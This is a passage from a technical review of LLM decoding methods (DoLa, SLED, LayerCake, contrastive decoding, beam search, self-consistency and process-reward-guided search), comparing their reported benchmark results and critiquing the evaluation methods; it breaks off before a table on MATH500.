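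### Do facts enter in the later layers?

DoLa assumes that later layers add facts that earlier ones lack. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the first layers mostly encode basic information such as parts of speech, and that in BERT, an older language model, neurons linked to particular facts are near the final layer. Wang and colleagues trace layer contrast in general to such findings.

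Chuang and colleagues also looked for the pattern in the 32-layer LLaMA-7B by asking which Nigerian first won a Nobel Prize and in what year. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the prediction remained far from the final one until the last few layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the prediction hardly changed after the middle layers.

They then ran the model over 3,250 passages with labelled names and recorded which even-numbered layer differed most from the final one at each token. For tokens in names, that layer was 22 or higher 57.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for other tokens, where it was usually layer 0.

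This is good evidence that predictions of names settle late, but a model can also settle late on a wrong name. The figures also don't fit a steady improvement from layer to layer, since for a quarter of name tokens the layer that differed most from the final one was layer 30, almost at the end.

Sometimes, also, the earlier layers are right and the final one is wrong. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, describe a problem about buying six toys at 10 each, with 10% off for four or more. After "6 x 10", the final layer favours "=", which leaves out the discount. Many intermediate layers favour another "x", which leads to the correct 6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54. Subtracting one of those layers would increase the wrong token's advantage.

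### Choosing the candidate layers

DoLa picks a layer automatically at each token, but only from a range chosen beforehand. Chuang and colleagues divided the layers into two ranges for LLaMA-7B and 13B, three for 33B and four for 65B, and used only the even-numbered layers. They tried each range on validation data, so each model needed only two to four trial runs.

For TruthfulQA, the DoLa paper split the questions in two, chose the range of candidate layers with the best MC3 score on one part, and tested it on the other. For FACTOR, the two parts were the news and Wikipedia passages. For GSM8K and StrategyQA, the paper chose the range using a random tenth of GSM8K's training problems.

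The highest range of layers worked best on TruthfulQA for every LLaMA model, and the lowest on FACTOR and GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues suggest that short TruthfulQA answers depend on a few key facts, while longer texts contain many ordinary tokens that don't need contrasting with a late layer. This is plausible, but it means a user must know the kind of task before choosing the range.

The DoLa paper also tests a static version that uses the same layer for every token. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, always using layer 30 gave an MC3 score of 40.0, compared with 32.1 when choosing a layer for each token. The static version also did better in seven of eight comparisons on FACTOR. Choosing a layer for each token did better on StrategyQA at all four model sizes and on GSM8K at three of them.

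Chuang and colleagues prefer the dynamic version because finding the best fixed layer takes 16 to 40 trial runs, and that layer may not be the best one for new questions. For LLaMA-7B, the best layer was 10 on one sample of GSM8K problems and 2 on another. Picking layers at random lowered FACTOR scores for the three larger models but slightly raised them for the smallest. The choice of layer therefore matters, but the layer that differs most from the final one isn't always the best.

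### The original results

The table gives Chuang and colleagues' results for the original LLaMA base models with and without DoLa. "Written answers" is the percentage of TruthfulQA responses that a fine-tuned GPT-3 classified as both true and informative.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
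| TruthfulQA, MC3 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 22.7 → 34.3 |
| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 → 64.1 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 70.5 → 72.9 |
| GSM8K | 10.8 → 10.5 | 16.7 → 18.0 | 33.8 → 35.5 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

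DoLa raised most scores, but by very different amounts. On MC1, only the smallest model improved by more than chance could explain, and the 33B model got slightly worse. On GSM8K, the 65B model gained 2.8 points, or about 37 problems, while the 7B model's score fell slightly.

DoLa's large gains in written answers don't always mean that the model made fewer false statements. The unmodified 33B model replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, which counts as true but uninformative. DoLa cut this to 8.2%. The share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, while the share of true ones fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the model had no comment under greedy decoding, but with DoLa it claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide. DoLa did correct mistakes on other questions, such as changing the date the Declaration of Independence was signed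 from July 4 to August 2, 1776.

The share of true answers rose by 10 points or more for the 7B and 13B models, which rarely refused to answer. These results are stronger because little of the gain came from fewer refusals.

DoLa also helped MPT-7B on most tests, though not on GSM8K. It failed on GPT-2 Medium (335 million parameters), whose score on FACTOR's news passages fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Chuang and colleagues suspect that such a small model knows too few facts for its layers to differ in a useful way.

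Outside tests on newer models are less encouraging. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found no gain from any of seven layer settings. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports almost no gain from 24 settings.

### Why the multiple-choice gains are so large

When DoLa generates text greedily, only the ranking of the possible tokens at each step matters. In a multiple-choice test, the tester adds up the scores of all the tokens in each ready-made answer and compares the totals, so two details that don't affect greedy generation can change the result.

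DoLa treats discarded tokens differently when it generates text and when it scores ready-made answers. In generation, they get a score of minus infinity and DoLa never picks them. In a ready-made answer, a single such token would make the total minus infinity, so Chuang and colleagues used −1,000 instead. That penalty is still far larger than any ordinary difference in scores, so the answer with the fewest discarded tokens nearly always ranks first. Because only the final layer determines which tokens are discarded, some of the multiple-choice gain may have nothing to do with the early layers.

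Applying a softmax after the subtraction would turn the scores back into probabilities, but Chuang and colleagues left it out for multiple-choice TruthfulQA because the results were better without it. For LLaMA-7B, MC2 was 52.2 with the softmax and 63.8 without, compared with 40.6 for the unmodified model, so half of the 23-point gain came from skipping this step. MC1 hardly changed, at 31.9 with the softmax and 32.2 without. Because MC2 is sensitive to the scale of the scores, it is the least reliable measure of what DoLa adds.

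### SLED: using every layer

*SLED* (Self Logits Evolution Decoding, 2024) uses all the early layers instead of picking one, and adjusts the final logits instead of replacing them.

It starts by comparing each early layer's logits with the final ones, for the model's top few tokens. If a given token were the right answer, training would push that token's logit up and the others down, in proportion to their probabilities. SLED measures how closely the actual change between the early and final layers matches this pattern for each token, using cosine similarity. It combines the results from all the layers into a share m(v) for each token, giving more weight to layers with closer matches. At a temperature of 1, the new logit is

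s′(v) = s(v) − α (p(v) − m(v))

where s(v) is the final logit, p(v) is the final probability and α controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose Seattle has a final probability of 0.50 and a share of 0.20, while Olympia has 0.40 and 0.70. With α at 2, Seattle's logit falls by 0.6 and Olympia's rises by 0.6, which is enough to put Olympia ahead. No logit can move by more than α, whereas DoLa's log ratio has no such limit.

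The SLED team tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral families, along with two Gemma models. On FACTOR's Wikipedia passages, SLED improved the six Llama 2 models by 4.7 to 9.1 points. On GSM8K, it never gained a full point.

In the same tests, DoLa often did worse than greedy decoding. Llama 2 70B's score on GSM8K fell from 56.3% with greedy decoding to 43.4% with DoLa. However, unlike Chuang and colleagues, the team let DoLa choose from all the early layers and applied no repetition penalty. With a penalty of 1.2, DoLa's StrategyQA score on Llama 2 13B rose from 65.6% to 67.2%, while SLED's fell from 66.8% to 60.9%.

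The team still makes a good argument against DoLa's selection rule. If the most different layer were the best one to subtract, having more layers to choose from should help. But with Llama 2 7B, DoLa did worse when it could choose from all 32 early layers than from only the lower half.

*Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), which introduces another successor to DoLa, reports that reproducing SLED on newer models required tuning two of its settings separately for each model. Rashtchian and Juan, who helped develop SLED, have since reported gains of up to 16% on Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral models. They report that SLED takes about 4% longer to run than DoLa.

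Two other methods use the trend across layers. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits across layers, and reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends the probabilities of important tokens beyond the last layer, and chooses the early layer by its entropy, without comparing it with the final one. Das, Jin and colleagues object that DoLa treats the final layer as the most reliable guide.

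### LayerCake: damaging the model on purpose

*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) runs the text through every layer but stops the model from attending to certain tokens, which produces a complete prediction with more mistakes. It then subtracts that prediction, rather than one from an early layer, from the normal prediction.

LayerCake chooses which tokens to hide based on measurements of attention in Llama 2 7B. In layers 0 to 4, most attention went to punctuation and the marker that opens the text. In layers 5 to 16, it shifted towards words that carry meaning. LayerCake makes one damaged prediction by hiding punctuation in the first group of layers and another by hiding content words in the second. It contrasts each with the normal prediction and averages the results. In one example, hiding these tokens changed the model's answer about Japan's most popular sport from baseball to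 sumo. Sumo is a plausible wrong answer, so subtracting a prediction that favours it should help the model avoid that mistake.

Wu and colleagues tested LayerCake on Llama 2 7B and 13B and Llama 3 8B. On the smallest model, LayerCake raised MC1 from 34.2 to 37.7 and MC3 from 32.6 to 38.1, while DoLa slightly lowered both. LayerCake also raised TriviaQA accuracy from 41.1% to 51.1%, while DoLa left it unchanged. On FACTOR's expert passages, LayerCake raised the score from 63.6% to 67.4%, and DoLa lowered it to 47.0%. LayerCake's gain there amounts to only nine of the 236 questions, but DoLa's loss is too large to be chance. LayerCake should also need much more computation than DoLa, because each damaged prediction requires its own pass through the layers.

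### Letting attention choose the layer

SLED and LayerCake change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from dropping DoLa's layer-selection rule. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps DoLa's score and changes only the layer-selection rule.

Their rules use the attention weights, which determine how much a layer draws on each earlier token. One rule picks the layer whose weights differ most from the final layer's, again measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Another picks the layer with the lowest attention entropy, which concentrates on the fewest tokens, and a third picks the layer with the highest. Sakai and colleagues reran DoLa alongside all three rules on six main models. The table gives MC3 on TruthfulQA for DoLa and the first two rules.

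| Model | Unmodified | DoLa | Most different attention | Lowest attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 36.0 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.6 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 29.9 |

On four of the six models, the choice of rule changes the score by little more than a point, while the contrast itself adds at least four. The exceptions are the two smallest LLaMA models. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa picked layer 16, the lowest in its range, more than 80% of the time, so its dynamic choice was close to a fixed one. The lowest-entropy rule spread its choices over layers 22 to 30 and scored six points higher. Chuang and colleagues likewise found that always using layer 30 worked better on this test.

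The new rules had less of an advantage on FACTOR, where none beat DoLa by more than two points on the six main models. DoLa lowered LLaMA-65B's score on the Wikipedia passages from 72.1% to 70.4%, although Sakai and colleagues ran that model in a compressed 8-bit form. On Gemma-2-2B, one of four additional models, DoLa cut accuracy on news from 67.7% without contrast to 46.5%. The lowest-entropy rule reduced this loss, with accuracy at 52.7%, but the other two rules did slightly worse than DoLa.

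The range of candidate layers can affect DoLa's accuracy far more than the rule for choosing among them. On FACTOR's Wikipedia passages, Sakai and colleagues limited DoLa to the upper half of the layers and found that it raised Gemma-7B's accuracy from 60.5% to 63.3%. The SLED team allowed all the early layers, and accuracy fell from 60.4% to 36.1%. Gemma, like MPT-7B, uses one matrix for both input and output, so its layer 0 prediction is very different from the final one, and a rule that selects the layer with the largest difference will tend to choose layer 0.

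## Which method does best when all are tested together?

Teams got very different results from DoLa and contrastive decoding depending on the settings they chose, so a fair ranking needs one team to run every method on the same models, prompts and questions. Shi and colleagues did this in 2024 with all six methods, six kinds of sampling and 16 test sets.

The main models were the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. The table gives the base model's score first and the chat model's second. The Wikinews column shows MAUVE scores for continuations of news articles. Only the chat model was tested on FActScore.

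| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Wikinews | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 13.9 / 24.8 | 12.8 / 12.8 | 17.8 / 17.2 | 40.1 / 58.3 | 44.7 |
| Beam search | 17.2 / 28.8 | 15.2 / 14.0 | 19.4 / 21.6 | 41.3 / 71.0 | 47.8 |
| Diverse beam search | 17.7 / 26.9 | 15.2 / 13.4 | 18.4 / 21.2 | 32.0 / 74.1 | 47.3 |
| Contrastive search | 14.6 / 25.7 | 14.6 / 13.4 | 17.4 / 17.4 | 96.7 / 70.4 | 46.1 |
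| Contrastive decoding | 17.2 / 26.5 | 14.0 / 14.0 | 18.2 / 17.4 | 85.2 / 74.3 | 46.1 |
| DoLa | 15.4 / 22.1 | 15.2 / 15.9 | 18.4 / 18.0 | 94.4 / 64.0 | 36.4 |
| Temperature sampling | 16.3 / 25.5 | 15.2 / 14.6 | 17.2 / 20.0 | 95.4 / 83.8 | 45.1 |

With the base model, beam search beat greedy decoding on eight of the eleven closed-ended tasks, and with the chat model it did so on all twelve test sets, including the open-ended ones. The main exception was summarisation with the base model, where beam search lowered the overlap with the reference summaries from 27.2 to 21.9 on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

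On open-ended text from the base model, greedy decoding and both kinds of beam search scored far below the other methods because their output was repetitive. Their news continuations scored between 1.5 and 2.9 on a diversity measure that runs from 0 to 100, compared with 94.0 for contrastive search. DoLa scored only 51.7 for diversity despite a MAUVE score of 94.4, so text can score high on MAUVE and still contain a good deal of repetition.

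Many of the smaller gaps in the table mean little. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the base model's range of 12.8% to 15.2% is a difference of four problems. Beam search's lead over greedy decoding on GSM8K is more reliable, at 44 problems for the base model and 53 for the chat model.

### The best of several tries

These scores also favour methods with more settings, because Shi and colleagues report each method's best result on each test set. They tried nine temperatures, six penalty strengths for contrastive search, five for contrastive decoding, four versions of diverse beam search, and two each of beam search and DoLa. Greedy decoding has no settings, so they tested only one version of it.

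Reporting only each method's best result favours methods tested with more settings. If all six settings of contrastive search had the same long-run accuracy as greedy decoding on HumanEval, 12.8%, chance would still give each result on the 164 problems a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the six results were independent, the best would be about 3.3 points too high on average, which is more than any method's lead over greedy decoding on the base model. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring settings often give the same answers. Choosing the settings on one set of problems and reporting the results on another would remove it.

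Shi and colleagues divided each score by the best score any method achieved on that test set, then averaged the results. They did this first with the best setting for each test set and then with a single setting throughout, to imitate a user who doesn't know what the next request will be and has to pick one setting for everything.

| Method | Base model, tuned / fixed | Chat model, tuned / fixed |
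|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 78.5 / 78.5 | 87.9 / 87.9 |
| Beam search | 81.0 / 80.7 | 96.4 / 95.0 |
| Diverse beam search | 79.3 / 76.5 | 95.8 / 95.5 |
| Contrastive search | 94.5 / 91.9 | 91.6 / 89.7 |
| Contrastive decoding | 92.9 / 83.5 | 92.8 / 89.4 |
| DoLa | 89.9 / 86.3 | 75.0 / 73.3 |
| Temperature sampling | 95.4 / 83.8 | 95.0 / 91.1 |

When one setting was used for every task, contrastive decoding and temperature sampling lost the most on the base model, because their best settings vary widely between tasks. Contrastive decoding usually did best with a β of 0.1 to 0.3 on closed-ended tasks and 0.9 on open-ended ones. The best temperatures were 0.1 to 0.4 on closed-ended tasks and 0.8 to 0.9 on open-ended ones. Beam search lost little. The fixed-setting scores are still slightly too high, because the setting was chosen for its results on these same tests.

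The base model's ranking depends mostly on three of the fourteen test sets, the open-ended ones. On the eleven closed-ended sets, the same calculation with tuned settings gives 95 for beam search, diverse beam search, contrastive decoding and temperature sampling, 94 for contrastive search, 93 for greedy decoding and 90 for DoLa. The methods score nearly the same except for DoLa, whose translations overlapped less with the references. Low-temperature sampling does as well as beam search with much less computation.

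Frustratingly Simple Decoding, which penalises repeated word sequences, had the best average on the base model, at 97.5 with tuned settings and 94.8 with fixed ones. Haoran Yang and Deng Cai worked on both the method and this comparison, so an outside test would be more convincing. For chat models, Shi and colleagues recommend beam search or diverse beam search.

### Instruction tuning and model size

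The choice of method matters less after instruction tuning. Across all the methods, including sampling, the standard deviation of GSM8K scores was about 3.3 points on the 7-billion-parameter base model and 1.6 points on its chat version. On the 70-billion-parameter chat model it was 1.2 points, no more than chance would produce on a test of this size. On that model, greedy decoding scored 51.9%, beam search 50.9% and contrastive decoding 52.2%.

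Shi and colleagues conclude that larger models also depend less on the decoding method, as measured by the standard deviation divided by the average score. On GSM8K, this ratio fell from 23% for the smallest base model to 12% for the largest. But the average score quadrupled over the same range, and the standard deviation roughly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.7 points. A user of the largest base model would therefore gain or lose more correct answers by changing method than a user of the smallest.

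Much of that spread comes from poor sampling settings, but contrastive decoding also helped more on the larger model. It raised the GSM8K score from 28.8% to 33.4% with 13 billion parameters and from 57.4% to 63.9% with 70 billion, the best result of any method at both sizes. These gains support O'Brien and Lewis's results on the earlier LLaMA models. However, the gains almost disappear on the chat versions, which are closer to what people use.

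The same pattern appears in Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024. Beam search raised the MBPP score from 43.2% to 49.8% on the base model, but only from 49.6% to 50.0% on the instruction-tuned one. On GSM8K, the gains were 2.7 and 1.4 points, respectively. Shi and colleagues did not test contrastive decoding or DoLa on this model.

### DoLa's failure to stop

With DoLa, the Llama 2 chat model often kept writing after it had finished its answer. In one example, it correctly calculated that five curtains needed 350 inches of fabric, offered further help, and then wrote "-1" over and over. A one-sentence summary ended with hundreds of closing brackets, and a news story ended with a long run of "MS."

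This probably explains much of DoLa's low FActScore of 36.4, since text that runs on past the end of a biography can add unsupported claims. It also explains why DoLa did poorly on so many tasks. Its overlap score on XSum was 8.8, about half of greedy decoding's 16.4. On AlpacaEval, its responses beat those of an older OpenAI model 55.4% of the time, compared with 76.4% for greedy decoding.

The plausibility constraint and repetition penalty in the original DoLa should both help here. Shi and colleagues describe the constraint for contrastive decoding but not for DoLa, and they mention no repetition penalty, so their version may differ from the one Chuang and colleagues tested. Their result is a good reason to check that DoLa stops properly on a given model, but it is weaker evidence that contrasting layers makes the content less accurate.

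The three best FActScores came from deterministic methods, which leads Shi and colleagues to suggest that the randomness of sampling may cause false statements. But greedy decoding is also deterministic, and it scored below four of the six sampling methods, so something else about beam search must account for its lead.

### Twenty solutions and a vote

Sampling has an advantage that doesn't show up when methods are compared on single answers. Self-consistency samples several solutions to the same problem and takes the most common final answer. It works when correct solutions tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do. Repeating greedy decoding doesn't help because it gives the same answer each time.

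With 20 solutions per GSM8K problem, voting clearly beat the best single answer from any deterministic method.

| Model | Best deterministic answer | Vote, temperature sampling | Vote, best sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.7% (diverse beam search) | 21.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.8% (beam search) | 36.9% | 37.8% |

The chat model's gain is 118 more correct answers out of 1,319. Voting worked best at a temperature of 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the chat model, well above the best temperatures for a single answer (0.2 and 0.5). A higher temperature makes each solution slightly less reliable, but it also makes the mistakes more varied, so they are less likely to outvote the right answer.

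The two sides used different amounts of computation. Generating 20 solutions takes about 20 times as many model runs as generating one greedy answer, while the beam search in the table kept eight partial texts. The comparison also works only for tasks with short final answers that a program can count. For maths problems, though, someone willing to run the model several times has little reason to look for the best way to generate a single answer.

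### Speed

Shi and colleagues measured how long each method took to generate 128 to 1,024 tokens with Llama 2 7B, relative to greedy decoding.

| Method | Time relative to greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| Sampling, Frustratingly Simple Decoding | About 1 |
| Beam search, diverse beam search | 1.13 to 1.41, rising with length |
| DoLa | Close to beam search on short texts, constant with length |
| Contrastive decoding | About 1.4, constant with length |
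| Contrastive search | 1.51 to 2.00, rising with length |

Contrastive search was the slowest method because of its look-ahead. Both contrastive search and beam search have a speed disadvantage that grows with the length of the text, so they are less attractive for long outputs.

These figures come from a GPU handling one request at a time, which leaves spare capacity to process several beams or candidates at once. A busy server would use that capacity for other requests, so the extra beams or candidates would slow it down more. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes diverse beam search and similar methods as impractical for serving many requests.

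### Medical text

*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, including Qwen3 with up to 14 billion parameters. It compared five deterministic methods with six kinds of sampling, but did not include contrastive decoding. The models translated medical text, summarised articles, answered questions, replied to health queries and wrote captions for scans.

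Beam search had the best average rank, followed by contrastive search and diverse beam search. The differences were mostly tiny. On translation with Qwen3-14B, for example, BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 1) was 0.443 for contrastive search, 0.442 for greedy decoding and 0.438 for beam search. The largest gain was in question answering, where beam search raised the overlap with reference answers from 0.384 to 0.420. DoLa scored slightly below greedy decoding on four of the five tasks, with no sign of the collapse seen on Llama 2 Chat.

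Only five of the 55 pairs of methods differed significantly, and in all five, beam search or diverse beam search beat a form of sampling at temperature 1. No method was significantly better than greedy decoding. Each task had only 100 examples. Presacan and colleagues also reported the best setting for each method, which again puts greedy decoding at a disadvantage.

The study mainly measured word overlap with one reference answer, which is a poor guide to medical accuracy because an answer with the wrong dose can share nearly every word with the right one. The results support beam search as a reasonable choice for text that should resemble a reference, but they don't show that beam search makes medical advice safer.

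Larger models were no less sensitive to the decoding method in these tests. Models specialised in medicine were more sensitive than general ones, so a result from a general chat model may not carry over to a specialised version.

### Can the model's confidence flag bad outputs?

The choice of decoding method also affects how well a model's probabilities can be used to identify its mistakes. A system could use these probabilities to send doubtful answers to a person. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, tested this with two scores, the log-probability of the whole output and the average entropy of the model's predictions during generation.

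They ranked the outputs by each score, removed the least confident first and tracked the average quality of the rest. The final measure compares this with removing the worst outputs first, which would score 100. A negative value means worse outputs tended to look more certain. The table gives averages over trivia questions, summaries, translations and code, with the log-probability result first and the entropy result second. The paper's printed averages for Llama 2 don't match its individual results, so those entries are recalculated from the individual results.

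| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B, tuned on human preferences | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 24.6 / 18.9 | 23.6 / 22.4 | 30.5 / 26.8 |
| Beam search | 23.5 / 15.1 | 14.0 / 4.1 | 26.5 / 22.5 |
| Diverse beam search | 15.9 / 8.0 | 12.8 / 3.5 | 23.9 / 18.7 |
| Contrastive search | 24.5 / 19.4 | 24.0 / 23.4 | 31.4 / 28.1 |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.1 / 30.5 | −19.1 / 15.3 | – |
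| DoLa | 23.4 / 14.7 | 19.7 / 18.0 | 30.8 / 25.4 |

Contrastive search did best on Llama 3 and Zephyr by both scores, but it never beat greedy decoding by much more than a point. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that it helps by reducing repetition, since repetition makes a model overconfident. Its lead over beam search is larger, especially on Llama 3. Beam search selects outputs for their high probability, so any bad output it selects is likely to look confident too.

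Contrastive decoding was clearly the best method on Llama 2 when the score was entropy, but it had the worst result in the table on Llama 3 when the score was log-probability. Its win on Llama 2 came from translation, which counts more than other tasks because the average includes three quality measures for it. On trivia questions, its entropy result was only about half that of greedy decoding.

The measure covers only how outputs are ranked, so a method could score well while producing worse text. For code, the scores were negative for nearly every method and model, so programs given higher confidence were, if anything, more likely to be wrong.

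### Comparisons from 2026

In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave each method one fixed setting, which avoids the bias from repeated tries. They asked eight small instruction-tuned models to recommend software packages for 4,000 programming tasks and counted how many of the recommended names did not exist. An attacker can register such a name and fill the package with malicious code.

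On average, 25.6% of the names were invented with greedy decoding, 29.7% with ordinary sampling and 38.0% with DoLa. Two DeepSeek-Coder models, with rates between 54% and 91%, account for most of DoLa's poor result. The greedy figures are also questionable, because for Llama 3.1 8B and the larger DeepSeek model they are identical to the sampling figures in all four programming languages, which would hardly ever happen with random sampling at temperature 1.

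Without Llama and both DeepSeek models, the average rates are 20.0% for greedy decoding, 22.1% for DoLa, 23.5% for contrastive decoding and 29.1% for sampling. Greedy decoding still has the lowest rate, but its lead over DoLa is smaller. The remaining five models are from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families and have at most 7 billion parameters. Giving all eight models information from a package registry cut their average rate to 18.1%, lower than any decoding method did, but made most of them worse at recommending JavaScript packages.

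Greedy decoding also did well in a test of models that describe images. *Visual* contrastive decoding subtracts the model's prediction for a distorted copy of the picture from its prediction for the original. According to *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026), the method's reported gains come from moving the output closer to greedy decoding. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture was 31.2% under plain sampling, 28.8% under visual contrastive decoding and 22.8% under greedy decoding. Comparing a new method only with sampling can therefore make the method look better than it is.

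Contrastive decoding can still help when the subtracted prediction isolates the right kind of error. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that subtracting predictions made from altered audio raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one listening benchmark from 69.6% to 82.7%. Two other models gained much less or got worse on some tests. DoLa was inconsistent and sometimes did worse than greedy decoding.

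### What the software still offers

The leading commercial models are missing from these comparisons because users can't run most of the methods on them. Hashimoto and colleagues described this limitation for GPT-4 and Gemini as recently as 2025.

Open-source software offers more methods, but support for the less common ones has shrunk. An older version of Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, the guide to its Transformers library, lists greedy decoding as the default and beam search, diverse beam search and contrastive search as built-in options. Version 5 keeps beam search but has moved diverse beam search to a separate add-on, according to a reply in the forum thread *Num_beam_groups removed in V5?*. Using it now means downloading outside code and explicitly agreeing to run it, which some organisations won't allow. Contrastive search is also an add-on now.

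Beam search is still available in model-serving software. The documentation for vLLM 0.18 includes it, and xLLM's *Offline Inference* guide has an example with a beam width of 2. But *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes it as largely abandoned in conversational and creative systems by 2026. Shi and colleagues' base-model results also favour beam search least for those uses, although on their chat model it beat greedy decoding there too.

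## Does searching for likelier text improve reasoning?

Beam search over tokens gave the smallest Llama 2 models a modest gain on GSM8K in Shi and colleagues' comparison. Searches for likelier text have produced both sizeable gains and clear losses on harder problems and with newer models. The results depend mainly on what the search adds at each stage and how it scores the candidates.

Step-level beam search adds a whole reasoning step at a time, such as a sentence or a paragraph, instead of a single token as in token-level beam search. A program can score every token in the vocabulary, but it can't list every possible next step, so it samples a few from the model to compare. Step-level search is therefore usually random, even though it keeps candidates by a fixed rule.

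The score can be the model's own probability, which takes almost no extra computation, or come from a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct.

### The same search with two scores

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested the same step-level search with two different scores on MR-BEN, which has 5,975 questions in ten subjects including maths, medicine and logic. The first score was the average log-probability of the whole text so far, including the question, and the second was a process reward model's estimate of the probability that the latest step was correct. At width k, the search samples k next steps for each of k partial solutions at temperature 0.7, then keeps the k highest-scoring of the k² candidates. At width 1, the model writes one sampled solution.

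| Model | Own probability, width 1 / width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 / width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.3% / 71.4% | 71.7% / 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% / 54.3% | 59.2% / 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.4% / 38.5% | 42.3% / 51.2% |

When the search scored text by the model's own probability, Qwen's results barely changed, Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral lost 3.9. Scoring with the process reward model instead produced gains of 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses are less certain than the gains, since the standard error for Llama at width 4 was 3.4 points. Dalal and colleagues stopped at width 4 because a single run on one subject took about a week on one GPU.

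In one biology question, the search had 12 candidates at the second step. A path to the wrong answer ranked first with a score of −3.0405, ahead of a path to the right one at −3.0496. In that subject, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections. Some of these close scores may have been between two equally good candidates rather than a right one and a wrong one. Averaging over the whole text also shrinks the differences, since much of the text is the same for every candidate.

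### Why the best of many scores is inflated

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring candidate in a large pool probably has a positive error, so its score overstates its quality. This overstatement tends to grow with the size of the pool.

Dalal and colleagues model a pool of n candidates in which one is right and the other n − 1 are wrong and equally bad. The right one is better by d, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The chance that a single error exceeds some level t is roughly exp(−t²/2s²). The largest error among the wrong candidates should therefore be near the level that only one of them is expected to exceed:

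(n − 1) exp(−t² / 2s²) = 1, so t = s √(2 log(n − 1))

The right candidate is a single draw, so on average it gets no such bonus. It stays ahead of the best wrong one, on average, as long as d is greater than t. Solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(d² / 2s²)

A modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. If d/s is 1, the limit is 2.6 candidates. Width 2 already produces four, so no width above 1 is safe. If d/s is 2.33, the exponent is 2.71 and the limit is about 16 candidates, which is width 4 in this search. If d/s is 3, the limit is 91 candidates, or width 9.

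The formula is meant to give a cautious estimate. It overstates the inflation in small pools, giving 2.33s for the largest of 15 errors when the average is 1.74s. Beam search also keeps several candidates, so the right one can remain even if it doesn't rank first.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every additional candidate is wrong. If each candidate had the same chance of being right, a higher score would always be better evidence of a right step, and a larger pool would help however noisy the scorer was. Random error alone would then make a wide search wasteful but not harmful. Losses like Llama's suggest that wrong steps sometimes score systematically higher than right ones.

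Dalal and colleagues did not measure d or s for either scorer. The ratio of 2.33 is the value that would fit gains up to width 4, so the experiments are consistent with the formula but do not test it closely. The experiments also never reached a width at which the process reward model stopped helping.

### When a process reward model makes things worse

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) used larger pools in *From Correctness to Utility*, and an ordinary process reward model did fail with them. Their search sampled stretches of up to 256 tokens at temperature 0.7 and scored the partial solutions with a learned model, not with the generating model's own probability. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for pools of 4 to 100 candidates per stage.

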